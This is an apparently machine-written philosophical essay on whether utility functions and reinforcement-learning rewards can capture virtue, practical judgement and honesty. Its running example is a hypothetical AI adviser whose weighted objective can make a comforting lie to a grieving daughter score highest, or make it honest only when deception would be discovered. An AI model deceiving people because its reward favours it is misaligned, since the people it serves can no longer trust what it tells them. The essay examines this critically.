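# Can AI objectives represent moral character and practical judgement?

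## What do weighted objectives and virtue ethics each say about acting well?

An AI system's objective is whatever its builders design or train it to score well on. It may be a formula that ranks outcomes, a stream of numerical rewards, or a list of criteria that a grader uses to mark each answer. All these forms turn the things people care about into quantities, and acting well means getting a higher score. Virtue ethics is a family of moral theories that starts instead with character. Character consists of settled dispositions, such as honesty, courage and kindness, that lead a person to notice what matters in a situation, respond to it with fitting feelings, and do the right thing for the right reasons. Buddhist, Hindu and Confucian thinkers have their own versions of virtue ethics, and the most influential Western version comes from Aristotle.

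Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, mostly frame their work in terms of objectives. Some philosophers think this framing leaves out what makes conduct good.

### Utility, reward and the weighted sum

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. An agent that cannot be sure what will follow from an action multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected utility:

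EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

Here a is the action, o runs over the possible outcomes, p is probability and u is utility. The agent takes the action with the highest total. A theorem from the 1940s gives the conditions under which an agent's preferences fit such a function. Duck of Minerva's *the value alignment problems problem* (2017) quotes a passage in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell equates the quality of a decision with the expected utility of its outcome, under a utility function that a human presumably specifies. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher whose argument the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, predicts that advanced systems will come to represent their own goals as utility functions and try to maximise them.

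Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, uses a reward function instead. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, describe the loop. The agent acts on what it knows of its surroundings, the action changes those surroundings, and the agent receives a reward, which it uses to improve its policy, the rule by which it picks actions. It learns to maximise the total over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

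r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1.

Both kinds of function must produce a single number, so a designer who cares about several things has to combine several scores into one. This step is called scalarisation. The simplest method is a weighted sum, in which each score is multiplied by a weight that represents its importance and the results are added.

### An adviser and a grieving daughter

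Suppose an AI adviser has access to a hospital's records, and a woman whose father has just died asks it whether he was in pain at the end. He was in pain for some hours. The adviser can say so flatly, say so gently and add that the nurses were treating the pain and that he was not alone, or tell her that he died peacefully. The scores below are invented and are out of ten. The last three columns give the weighted sum for three different weights on kindness, with the rest of the weight on honesty.

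| Option | Honesty | Kindness | Kindness weight 0.1 | Kindness weight 0.5 | Kindness weight 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt truth | 9 | 3 | 8.4 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Gentle truth | 8 | 7 | 7.9 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| Comforting lie | 1 | 8 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 7.3 |

With equal weights, the gentle truth has the highest total. If kindness has weight w and honesty has weight 1 − w, the blunt truth totals 9 − 6w, the gentle truth 8 − w and the lie 1 + 7w. The blunt truth has the highest total only when w is below 0.2. The gentle truth and the lie tie when 8 − w = 1 + 7w, or w = 0.875, and above that the lie has the highest total.

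"Trading off" here means that the weights set how many points of honesty a point of kindness is worth. Moving from the gentle truth to the lie gives up seven points of honesty for one point of kindness. At equal weights, this gives a much lower total. At w = 0.875, a point of kindness is worth exactly seven points of honesty, so the total stays the same. In a weighted sum, the lie differs from the other options only in its scores. If those scores had no upper limit, enough kindness would outweigh any amount of dishonesty, as long as kindness had some weight.

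Duck of Minerva raises the concern that an AI may maximise one value at the expense of others because of how people have to specify values to a machine. The adviser is a small example. If its designer records only whether relatives feel comforted, this in effect sets w to 1. The lie then scores higher than the truth, 8 points to 7, even though the designer never decided that lying is acceptable.

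Uncertainty and time complicate the calculation, but it is still a weighted sum. If there is one chance in five that the gentle wording hurts as much as the blunt truth, its expected score at equal weights is 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 6, or 7.2, which is still the best of the three. Time matters more because it can change the ranking. At a kindness weight of 0.9, the lie leads by 0.2. If the daughter later reads the records herself, and her discovery lowers the reward at the next step by one point, a discount factor of 0.9 lowers the lie's score by 0.9 and puts the gentle truth ahead again. The adviser would learn to tell the truth, but only because she will find out, and if she had no access to the records, the lie would still lead.

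The weights also can't be applied until someone has decided that this lie deserves an 8 for kindness and this gentle answer a 7. Those scores are judgements about a particular woman and a particular death, and virtue ethicists think that making such judgements well is a large part of acting well.

### Aristotle on virtue and judgement

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues by elimination that a virtue is a state of character, meaning how well or badly a person stands towards feelings such as anger. A virtue cannot be a feeling, because people are blamed for being angry in a certain way, not simply for being angry. It also cannot be the capacity to feel, because people have that by nature. Unlike a stone, which cannot be trained to rise even by throwing it upwards ten thousand times, people acquire virtues by practice and become just by doing just acts.

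Aristotle's full definition makes virtue a state concerned with choice that lies in a "mean" relative to the person. A rational principle determines this mean, in the way that a person of practical wisdom would determine it. The mean depends on the person, so it can't be found by averaging. Aristotle's example is a trainer who knows that ten pounds of food is too much for someone and two pounds too little. The trainer shouldn't simply order six, which may be too little for the wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. Similarly, if the gentle truth is the right answer, it is right because it suits this woman now, not because it falls between bluntness and lying. Some acts, such as theft and murder, are wrong in any amount.

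The idea of learning by practice raises a puzzle. If people become just by doing just acts, they would seem to be just already, since they are doing them. Aristotle answers with a comparison to grammar. A person can produce a correct sentence by luck or because somebody else suggested it, and is a grammarian only if the sentence comes from his own knowledge of grammar. Virtue asks for more still. In a craft it is enough that the product be good, but an act that looks just is not yet an act done justly. For that the agent must meet three conditions:

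- he must know what he is doing;
- he must choose the act, and choose it for its own sake;
- he must act from a firm and unchangeable character.

Three hospital clerks might each tell the daughter the truth gently, in the same words. One reads from a script. Another wants to avoid a complaint. The third tells her because she asked and it is true, puts it gently because she is grieving, and would do the same on any other day with nobody listening. All three do what an honest and kind person would do, but only the third acts out of honesty and kindness. This is why Aristotle says that choice distinguishes characters better than actions do. He also treats feelings as evidence of character, so someone who abstains from a pleasure but resents having to is not yet temperate.

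Practical wisdom (*phronesis* in Greek) is the intellectual half of the account. Aristotle defines it as a reasoned and true state of capacity to act with regard to human goods. He distinguishes it from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set oneself, which deserves praise if the goal is noble and is "mere smartness" if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and a true grasp of which goals are worth pursuing. He thinks only a good person has that grasp, because vice distorts a person's judgement of goals. An AI system that maximises any objective its designers give it has something close to Aristotle's cleverness, and much of the dispute is about whether it could also have practical wisdom.

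Practical wisdom also deals with particulars. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for his health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome. General knowledge has to be applied to the case at hand, and in Aristotle's view no further rule guarantees that it will be applied correctly. It is hard to settle by reasoning how long and how far one may be angry before deserving blame, and there, he says, "the decision rests with perception". The nearest comparison he offers for this perception, which is not eyesight, is seeing that the figure in front of one is a triangle. He thinks it comes with experience, which is why, he says, there are young mathematicians but no young people of practical wisdom. For the adviser, situational perception would mean seeing that the daughter's question is partly about whether he was alone, before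 scoring any answer.

Aristotle still leaves room for calculation, describing the good deliberator as someone who can aim, "in accordance with calculation", at the best that action can attain for human beings. Berberich and Diepold quote the line as evidence that virtue ethics already has room for a value-maximising policy. This reads a good deal into it. Aristotle says that the wise person aims at the best, but nothing in the passage makes the best a sum of scores, and the same book denies practical wisdom to anyone who calculates well towards a bad end. The passage is still a fair reason not to picture the virtuous person as someone who never compares options.

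### Hursthouse on right action

Aristotle describes the good person more fully than the right act, and critics have long complained that virtue ethics offers guidance on how to be but not on what to do. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse gave the best-known modern answer. Her *Virtue Theory and Abortion* (1991) lays out the theory in the same steps as its rivals. Act-utilitarianism starts from the premise that an action is right if and only if it promotes the best consequences, and adds that the best consequences are those that maximise happiness. Her virtue theory starts from the premise that an action is right if and only if it is "what a virtuous agent would do in the circumstances". It adds that a virtuous agent has and exercises the virtues, which are character traits a human being needs to flourish or live well. The adviser's objective has exactly the same structure as act-utilitarianism,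 with the weighted sum in place of happiness.

She later refined the premise. Kawall (2014), in *Qualified Agent and Agent-Based Virtue Ethics and the Problems of Right Action*, quotes her 1999 version, which defines the right action as what a virtuous agent would "characteristically" do. This wording excludes what good people do when they are exhausted or drugged. That version also makes an exception for tragic dilemmas, where a person can decide rightly and yet do something too terrible to be called right action.

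Hursthouse does offer rules, one for each virtue and vice, such as "be honest" and "do not be cruel". The difficulty lies in applying them. She gives an example very similar to the adviser's, in which someone hesitates to tell a hurtful truth, thinking that lying would be kind but dishonest. Hursthouse says this person may need to realise that concealing this sort of truth is not kind to anyone, rather than that one virtue matters more than the other.

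In terms of the table, she would leave the weights alone and dispute the 8. If the lie's kindness score fell to anything below 7, the gentle truth would beat it on both counts and no weighting whatever could bring the lie back. So the point does not refute weighted objectives, which could carry the corrected scores perfectly well. It relocates the difficulty, from choosing the weights to understanding what kindness is. (The philosopher John McDowell holds a stronger view, on which some considerations cease to count in a situation at all, an effect he calls silencing.)

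Hursthouse's account has a weakness that bears on AI. Saving a drowning person is surely right because it saves a life, not because a virtuous agent would do it. David Copp and David Sobel raised this objection in 2004, as did Julia Driver in 2006. Kawall responds that Hursthouse can agree, since her theory already uses ideas about what benefits people. But then the virtuous agent seems to be a reliable guide to a goodness that exists independently of her, and an engineer could ask why a machine should not aim at that goodness directly. Kawall replies that, for Hursthouse, rightness is closely tied to human flourishing but does not consist in maximising it, though he acknowledges that this needs further explanation.

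### The charge against utility functions

In *Moral machines*, the ethicists Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor (2020) criticise alignment research for favouring concepts that suit computers, such as utility functions, system goals, agent preferences and value optimisers, which they argue "do not have intrinsic ethical significance". They claim that nobody can be sure an AI at or above human level will be safe and do good unless it has something like a virtuous character of its own, and they recommend developing such a character as a better long-term aim for safety research than value alignment.

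The point about significance is hard to deny as far as it goes, since a function that gives its highest number to the cruellest answer is still a utility function. A defender of objectives can reply that the ethics lies in what people choose to score and how. The objection therefore succeeds only if something important about acting well is lost whatever they choose. The claim about safety is bolder. Nobody can test an advanced system in every situation it will meet, and good behaviour from a firm character is more likely to carry over to untested situations than good behaviour that depends on, say, whether the daughter can read the records. That is a reason to care about what goes on inside a system, even one that seems safe because it reliably does what a virtuous person would do. The word "unless" makes the claim so strong because it implies that only virtue could give such assurance, which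 is a separate question.

Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, shares part of the complaint. In *Artificial virtuous agents*, Stenseke (2021) observes that maximising utility fits naturally with the reward functions of reinforcement learning, but that behind rules and utility functions "there is no moral character to speak of". He cites a 2020 survey of more than fifty implementations in machine ethics, none of which had virtue ethics as its main focus. Yet his own design for an artificial virtuous agent includes a reward, which he ties to *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for flourishing. He evidently thinks that a number with no ethical significance of its own can be useful for building character.

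### Choices, reasons and dispositions

Stenseke can hold both views because the debate runs together three questions that can have different answers:

- Can an objective match a virtuous agent's choices?
- Can it match the agent's reasons?
- Can training on it produce the disposition?

An objective matches an agent's choices if it ranks the options as the agent does. This is easy in the daughter's case, since equal weights already rank the gentle truth highest. It is harder for one function to match the agent's choices in every situation. There may also be no single set of choices to match. Hursthouse says two virtuous people in the same circumstances may act differently and both act rightly, as when one takes her father off life support and the other leaves him on it. An objective would have to allow both choices.

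Matching reasons is more demanding. Every kindness weight between 0.2 and 0.875 leads the adviser to give the daughter the same answer, so we cannot tell from the answer which weights produced it, let alone whether anything like concern for her did. Judging people is difficult for the same reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics*, it would be reckless to credit someone with a virtue because of one act or even a run of similar acts, especially without knowing the person's reasons. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine following a utilitarian or Kantian theory would not be making moral judgements in the essay's sense, even if its behaviour was moral according to that theory. Berberich and Diepold set aside the question of whether a machine makes real moral judgements. They use "moral" in a functional sense, and for practical purposes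 count a machine as moral if people cannot tell its moral behaviour from a human being's.

Virtue ethicists disagree about how much a right choice is worth without the right reasons. Suppose someone pulls a child from a river for the reward money. Kawall reports that Hursthouse allows a loose sense in which this person acts rightly, while Michael Slote, who derives rightness from motives, holds that the action is wrong. On Slote's view, perfectly matching a virtuous person's choices would achieve very little.

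An objective that describes virtue poorly can still be good for training a system to become virtuous. Praise is not part of why honesty matters, but a child whose parents praise them for owning up may in time become honest and stop looking for the praise. Berberich and Diepold hope for something similar in machines, using a moral reward shaped by other people's reactions, the system's reflection on its own past actions and the observation of moral exemplars. But a child may instead learn to own up only when a parent is in the room. Aristotle thought habituation worked on people because nature had made them able to receive the virtues, and that it would never work on a stone. Whether a trained system is more like the person or the stone is a question for experiment more than for definition, and the answer may come in degrees, since even fairly virtuous people have blind spots, as the Stanford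 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

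## Can any pattern of virtuous choice be written as a utility function?

A utility function can easily match an honest and kind person's answer to the grieving daughter. The harder cases include those where such a person refuses to take the action that would do the most good. A theorem from economics gives the conditions under which a matching function exists. When someone's choices seem to break those conditions, philosophers can redescribe the options so that the conditions hold. Together, the theorem and this redescription cover nearly every pattern of choice, which is itself a problem.

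### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern identified four conditions, or axioms, that an agent's preferences must meet for expected utility to describe them. The preferences are between gambles, and a sure thing counts as a gamble with one possible result. The examples for the last two axioms come from Skoviak's *Decision Theory and Virtue Ethics* (2016).

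- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** An agent who likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, likes x at least as much as z.
- **Continuity.** Suppose someone would rather drive to work than cycle, and would rather cycle than walk. If her car is likely enough to break down and leave her walking, she prefers to cycle. If it is reliable enough, she prefers to risk the car.
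- **Independence.** Someone who prefers hot dogs to hamburgers also prefers "hot dog on heads, salad on tails" to "hamburger on heads, salad on tails". The salad is common to both gambles and makes no difference.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that

the agent likes A at least as much as B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B).

The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, as a temperature scale is. We can therefore set the utility of the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with chance p of the best and 1 − p of the worst.

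With equal weights, the adviser's three answers had totals of 7.5 for the gentle truth, 6 for the blunt truth and 4.5 for the lie. Since 6 is halfway between 7.5 and 4.5, this adviser is indifferent between telling the blunt truth and tossing a coin to decide between the gentle truth and the lie. Many honest people would refuse the coin toss. If they would accept some smaller chance of lying, a higher utility for the blunt truth fits their preferences. But a person who would not accept any chance of lying in return for a gentler wording violates the continuity axiom, and no real-valued utility function describes her preferences.

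That refusal may not be a virtue, though. Skoviak points out that an absolute rule against killing, if it covers unintended deaths, forbids every act with even a tiny chance of killing someone. A rescuer who followed it would have to leave trapped miners underground whenever the rescue might kill them. A brave and humane person would surely go in, so continuity excludes fewer good people than it first seems to.

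The theorem does not concern motives. A preference here is a disposition to choose one thing over another, and the function is a compact description of many such dispositions. The agent need not know the function, calculate with it or want utility. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, illustrates this with the philosopher David Lewis, who believed that rational people maximise expected value but also that consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome, was "all wrong as everyday ethics". Nolan thinks the two beliefs can fit together. In his example, a captain orders a soldier to plant a flag on a hill, and she climbs it because she wants to follow orders and believes this is the order. A utility function describes what she does, but she has no prior fondness for flags on hills, and the order explains why planting one now has such a high utility for her.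 An honest person's utilities could likewise come from recognising what honesty requires.

### How to consequentialise a theory

The theorem doesn't specify what counts as an outcome. If outcomes include only how people feel afterwards, then a comforting lie and an equally comforting truth have the same outcome. If an honest person prefers to tell the truth, no utility function over those outcomes can represent her choices. This can be fixed by describing outcomes more fully. To consequentialise a moral theory is to find a ranking of outcomes on which "do whatever has the best outcome" gives the same verdicts as the theory. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes the philosopher James Dreier's 1993 recipe for doing this, which is to take whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant "and build them into the consequences". For example, if the theory forbids breaking promises,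 a broken promise is counted as a bad consequence.

For the adviser, this takes three steps.

1. *Put the act into the outcome.* According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, philosophers now usually take an act's outcome to include everything that would be the case if the agent did it. That includes the fact that the act is a lie, and even the agent's motive. "Comforted by a lie" and "comforted by the truth" are now separate outcomes with separate numbers.

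2. *Put the agent in.* Suppose two nurses will each lie to the daughter unless the adviser lies to her first. If lies are simply bad, two are worse than one, and the function favours the adviser's lie. An honest person would still refuse. To match her, the adviser's function has to rank its own lie below two lies by other people.

3. *Put the time in.* The adviser might be able to avoid two lies next week by telling one today. If an honest person would refuse here as well, the function has to rank a lie told now below two of its own lies told later.

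A function can do all this by subtracting 10 for the adviser's own lie now, 2 for each of its own later lies and 1 for each lie by somebody else. Refusing then subtracts 2 in the case of the nurses and 4 in the case of next week, while lying subtracts 10. With eleven nurses, though, refusing subtracts 11, so the adviser lies. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder, 2017) describes how to rule that out. An absolute ban on lying becomes, roughly, an infinite disvalue that each agent attaches to her own lies. This again violates continuity. Any gamble with any chance of such a lie has an expected utility of minus infinity, so a one-in-a-million risk of lying gets the same value as a certainty of lying.

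The philosopher Douglas Portmore describes a more general method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. It takes a theory's verdicts as given and ranks the outcome of every act the theory permits above the outcome of every available act it forbids. For Hursthouse's theory, this means ranking any outcome in which the agent does what a virtuous person would characteristically do above any available outcome in which she does something else. The method needs no information about honesty, kindness or any other particular consideration. This is a problem for an engineer, because nobody can write the function down without already knowing what a virtuous person would do in each case.

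Writing moral verdicts as a utility function can still be useful. The philosopher Seth Lazar consequentialises his own non-consequentialist theory because, once its verdicts about cases with full information form a ranking, he can use decision theory to work out what to do when information is incomplete. A designer who trusts people's judgements about clear cases, and wants an AI system to handle uncertain ones, has much the same reason to do this. But verdicts of right and wrong only rank acts, and expected utility also depends on the size of the gaps between them. A penalty of 10 for lying and a penalty of 100 both forbid the lie in the case of the nurses, yet they allow very different risks of lying. The designer would also need judgements about how much worse one act is than another.

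### The guest and the last apple

The best-known example of redescription comes from the economist Amartya Sen. At the end of a dinner, one apple is left in the basket. A polite guest would like it but takes nothing, because she doesn't want to take the last one. If there had been two, she would have taken one.

Described in terms of what she ends up with, her choices look inconsistent. When her options are an apple and nothing, she chooses nothing. When somebody adds a second apple, which she doesn't take, she switches to having an apple. No ranking of "apple" and "nothing" fits both choices. Yet there is nothing odd about her, and the description is at fault. Three outcomes are in play:

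| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Take an apple and leave one for someone else | 2 |
| Take nothing | 1 |
| Take the last apple | 0 |

With one apple in the basket, taking nothing scores 1 and taking the apple scores 0, so she takes nothing. With two, taking an apple scores 2 and taking nothing scores 1, so she takes an apple. These scores make her ranking consistent.

This redescription is fair because the guest herself would say, if her host asked why she took nothing, that it was the last apple. But suppose another guest chooses tea over coffee, then coffee over tea, and can't name any difference between the occasions. An economist could still call him consistent by treating "tea at 8.15" and "tea at 8.20" as different outcomes. If every difference counts, no one is ever inconsistent, so redescription needs a limit. The natural limit is to treat two outcomes as different only if the difference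 matters to a sensible person. Seeing why the difference matters in the apple case takes a grasp of politeness, so moral judgement goes into the list of outcomes before anyone assigns a number.

### Brown's three conditions

Campbell Brown set out to show that consequentialising has limits even on terms that favour it. He lets an outcome be the entire world that would result from an act, and he ignores uncertainty. A theory counts as consequentialist, in his sense, if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds such that the right acts are always those with the top-ranked worlds. Brown proves that a theory passes this test if and only if it meets three conditions:

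- **Agent neutrality.** Any two agents who face the same set of worlds have the same right choices.
- **No moral dilemmas.** In every choice, at least one option is right.
- **Dominance.** If x is right and y is wrong in one choice, then y is wrong in every choice that includes x.

The harder half of the proof builds the ranking from pairwise choices. Option y counts as at least as good as x if y is right when x and y are the only options. This ranking must be transitive. Suppose it isn't, so that y is at least as good as x, and z at least as good as y, but z is not at least as good as x. Then only x is right in a choice between x and z, so by dominance z is wrong when all three are available. If y were right among the three, dominance would make z wrong in a choice between y and z, but z is right in that choice. So y is also wrong among the three, and the same reasoning about x and y shows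 that x is wrong too. Having no right option is a moral dilemma, which the second condition excludes.

The honest adviser violates agent neutrality, because it must avoid its own lies and a nurse must avoid hers. One could instead rank pairs of a world and a person, but Brown shows that too many rankings would then fit. What anyone should do never depends on how the adviser's lying in one world compares with a nurse's lying in another, so nothing determines which should rank higher. He concludes that such theories give each person something different to maximise, and that there is no single good for everyone. This matters much less to someone designing one adviser, who needs only a function that fits that adviser's choices, than to a philosopher who wants a theory of the good.

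Dominance fails when the standard depends on which other options are available. Brown's example is a theory on which an act is right if it produces at least 80 per cent of the well-being that the best alternative would. The same rule can be applied to generosity, with gifts in place of well-being. If a donor could give 80, 100 or 120, the cut-off is 96, so 100 is acceptable and 80 is mean. If she could give 60, 80 or 100, the cut-off is 80, so 80 is generous enough. Under dominance, if 80 is wrong and 100 is right in one choice, 80 cannot be right in any other choice that includes 100.

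Sen's guest only appears to break dominance, because Brown's outcomes are whole worlds, and a world with an apple left in the basket is different from a world without one. A defender of the donor could likewise say that "giving 80 when she could have given 120" is a different outcome from "giving 80 when she could have given 100". If worlds include such facts, each belongs to only one set of options and dominance never applies. Brown notices the parallel problem for agents. If no world were open to more than one agent, neutrality "would have no bite". He avoids this by assuming that any agent could face any set of worlds, though he admits that the assumption is unrealistic. The strength of these two limits therefore depends on what an outcome is allowed to include.

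### When no available act is right

Moral dilemmas are harder to represent with a utility function. Hursthouse allows for tragic dilemmas, and Nolan reports that Lewis thought even a single virtue could involve conflicting demands. Suppose a doctor has carelessly promised each of two patients, Ann and Ben, the last dose of a drug, and half a dose is useless. She can give it to Ann, to Ben or to neither. On a strict view of promises, each choice is wrong because it breaks at least one promise. But if she ought to maximise a utility function, at least one of the three choices must be right, because one will have the highest value or tie for it.

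The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two replies from consequentialisers. Dreier argues that a theory with such dilemmas is implausible anyway, so failing to match it is no loss. Brown also finds dilemmas implausible. Martin Peterson instead lets the ranking go round in a circle, so that each option ranks below another and all of them come out wrong. For the doctor, this could mean putting Ann's treatment above Ben's, Ben's above treating neither, and treating neither above treating Ann. This gives the strict verdict, but it is hard to believe that leaving both patients untreated is better than treating Ann. A utility function also can't represent a circular ranking, because three numbers can't each be higher than the next all the way round. Brown thinks it doesn't help to leave gaps in the ranking, where two outcomes aren't equal but neither is better, because an option that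 nothing outranks is one of the best and must be permissible.

Hursthouse's distinction between deciding rightly and acting rightly suggests a more modest answer. If a good doctor would give the dose to the sicker patient, a function can match her decision by ranking that option highest. However, the ranking doesn't show that the best option was still wrong. A designer could add a threshold score below which even the highest-scoring act counts as wrong, but couldn't infer where to set it from the choices alone. This omission hardly matters for picking an action, but it matters more for character, because a doctor who saw her choice as simply correct might never think of apologising to the patient she let down.

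### Right verdicts without the motive

Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010), in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, argue that standard decision theory is not exclusively consequentialist, because it can accommodate plausible versions of the other ethical theories. They add that some variations of those theories fit less easily, so decision theory is not necessarily neutral.

The cases above suggest roughly which versions of virtue ethics a utility function can represent. A version fits well if it holds that a good person always has at least one right option, accepts small risks of doing wrong for enough good, and changes her choices only for reasons that can be included in the description of an outcome. The adviser's kind of honesty fits if the function takes into account who lies and when. A version with absolute prohibitions is hard to reconcile with the continuity axiom, and one with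 real tragic dilemmas loses some of its verdicts when written as a utility function.

Colyvan and colleagues also worry that a model may get every verdict right and still lose, or represent poorly, the motivation behind the theory and the psychology of the people who hold it. The adviser's function, for example, subtracts 10 for its own lies and 1 for anybody else's, which is rather unattractive as a motive. Taken literally, it describes someone anxious to keep a clean record, whereas an honest person refuses to lie because the daughter is owed the truth. The philosopher Christopher Howard makes this complaint about a killing. If the mafia will murder five people unless you murder a sixth, he argues, the reason to refuse is the value of that sixth person, and a preference for keeping your own hands clean is self-indulgent by comparison.

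Portmore replies that the preference can itself be explained. You owe the victim respect, so you ought to prefer not to kill him, and that is why not killing him ranks higher for you. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it doesn't help much with the utility function, because the respect appears only in the explanation of the numbers. A self-righteous person and a respectful one could have exactly the same numbers. Adding motives to the outcomes isn't enough either. A function can rank "tells the truth out of concern" above "tells the truth to avoid a complaint", but a clerk whose only worry is complaints can't choose to be concerned instead.

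Skoviak finds no fundamental incompatibility between virtue ethics and decision theory, but aims only to model the decisions of an ideal moral agent, not to describe anyone's psychology. The compatibility therefore covers the agent's choices but not the reasons for them. Capturing those reasons requires either a richer kind of model, such as the approach to formally representing moral theories that Dietrich and List (2017) propose in *What Matters and How It Matters*, or evidence other than choices.

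### The triviality objection

We can give any agent a utility function by assigning 1 to whatever it actually does at each moment and 0 to everything else. A saint, a swindler and even a stone each maximise a function built this way. Nolan cites a 1991 result by Graham Oddie and Peter Milne that a very wide range of moral codes can be written as a requirement to maximise some quantity, if one is free to make up the quantity. We therefore learn almost nothing about a virtuous person from the fact that she has a utility function.

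Theories can also be rewritten in other directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory by saying that the right act is the one that shows proper respect for humanity, and that an act shows this respect if and only if it maximises pleasure over pain. Just as this rewriting doesn't show that utilitarians are really Kantians, a consequentialised version of Hursthouse's theory is no evidence that virtue is really about maximising something.

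Critics who say that no utility function could match a virtuous agent's choices are mostly wrong. But their mistake doesn't much help those who defend utility functions as a way to represent virtue, because the matching function may only list what the agent does. The same point weakens predictions, such as Omohundro's, that advanced systems will come to maximise utility functions. Even a system that answers one question truthfully and then switches itself off has a utility function, so knowing that a system has one isn't enough to predict whether it will gather resources or resist correction.

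The claim that an agent's choices maximise something rules out very little, but it does rule out some patterns. With a fixed list of outcomes, no utility function can represent an agent who prefers the gentle truth to the blunt truth, the blunt truth to the lie, and the lie to the gentle truth. The same is true of Brown's donor. Brown compares "the good" to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning bodies gave off. "The thing that ought to be maximised ought to be maximised" is false if there is no such thing, even though it sounds empty. The claim rules out less as the outcomes on the list are described more finely.

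The more useful reply is to restrict the function's form. Grietzer's essay *After Orthogonality*, in The Gradient, accepts that any policy can be rewritten as a utility function and so defines a consequentialist agent more narrowly. When such an agent reasons ideally about whether to perform an act, it calculates expected utility with a function that has "low sensitivity" to whether it performs the act, holding everything else about the world's history constant. We can test the adviser by comparing a history in which it deceives the daughter with one in which a nurse deceives her in the same words and everything else is the same. If only her comfort counts, the two histories have the same utility. With the function that subtracts 10 for the adviser's own lie and 1 for a nurse's, their utilities differ by nine points.

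A simple version shows what the restriction rules out. Let

u = V + s × a

where V is the value of everything apart from the act, a is 1 if the adviser lies and 0 if it doesn't, and s is the extra value, usually negative, of its being the one who lies. Low sensitivity means that s is small compared with the differences in V that are usually at stake. If s is −0.5, the adviser lies whenever lying raises V by more than half a point. Someone who refuses to lie for a gain of five points must have an s of −5 or lower, which makes her no consequentialist in Grietzer's sense if five points is a lot. The section's question now has a definite answer: under this restriction, some ordinary honest behaviour has no utility function that fits.

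Grietzer's preferred agent, which promotes honesty only by honest means, may also have a utility function of the unrestricted kind, but an "unnatural-looking" one built from concepts that mix acts with their results. Grietzer seems right to concede this. The dispute is then about which functions are simple enough for people to specify and for a system to learn.

The definition gives no exact value for "low", and it is often hard to hold everything else constant, since removing a lie normally removes the deception as well. It also describes how an agent reasons, and behaviour is an imperfect guide to reasoning. For example, an adviser that tells the truth only because the daughter can read the records looks honest as long as she can read them.

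## Which virtuous behaviour can a reward function not express?

A utility function can score a whole course of events at once, including every promise, lie and apology in it. A reinforcement learning system usually gets a number at each step that scores only what has just happened. This makes it harder to reward things that a good person does because of what happened earlier, or because of what could have happened but didn't. Several formal results show what such rewards leave out, though they can capture some of it if the designer describes the situation more fully.

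### Markov rewards

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. It has six parts:

- a set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action;
- a starting state, or probabilities for several;
- a discount factor γ;
- a reward function.

"Markov" means the present state contains everything relevant to what comes next. A Markov reward R(s, a, s′) depends only on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. The value of a policy π, V(π), is the discounted total reward the agent can expect from following it. A policy is optimal if no other has a higher value.

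Suppose the adviser's state consists only of the daughter's question and her father's records. Yesterday a nurse promised that someone would phone the daughter before the post-mortem, but nobody wrote it down. The adviser's state is the same whether or not the nurse made the promise, so no Markov reward can train it to phone only when the promise was made.

### The reward hypothesis and its five axioms

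In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues suggested that maximising reward is also enough to produce most, if not all, of the abilities that researchers study in natural and artificial intelligence. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied that a single reward is not enough. If Sutton's hypothesis is true, and being fair or honest is a goal like any other, then some reward function captures that goal.

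Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what the hypothesis assumes. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They prove that a Markov reward fits these preferences if and only if they meet the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The fifth axiom says that this multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. Utility then builds up one step at a time:

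u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Under a Markov reward, an earlier step can weaken a preference between two futures but can't reverse it, whereas promises do reverse preferences. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug left. If she has just promised it to Ann, she would rather give it to Ann than to Ben, and if she has just promised it to Ben, she prefers the opposite. The two futures are the same in both cases but she ranks them differently, so no Markov reward over those steps can represent her preferences. Gratitude, apology and loyalty work the same way, because they all respond to something someone has already done.

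The original four axioms can also exclude goals. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that the completeness axiom excludes values that people can't compare, and they urge designers to learn what each of the five axioms excludes.

### Treating like cases alike

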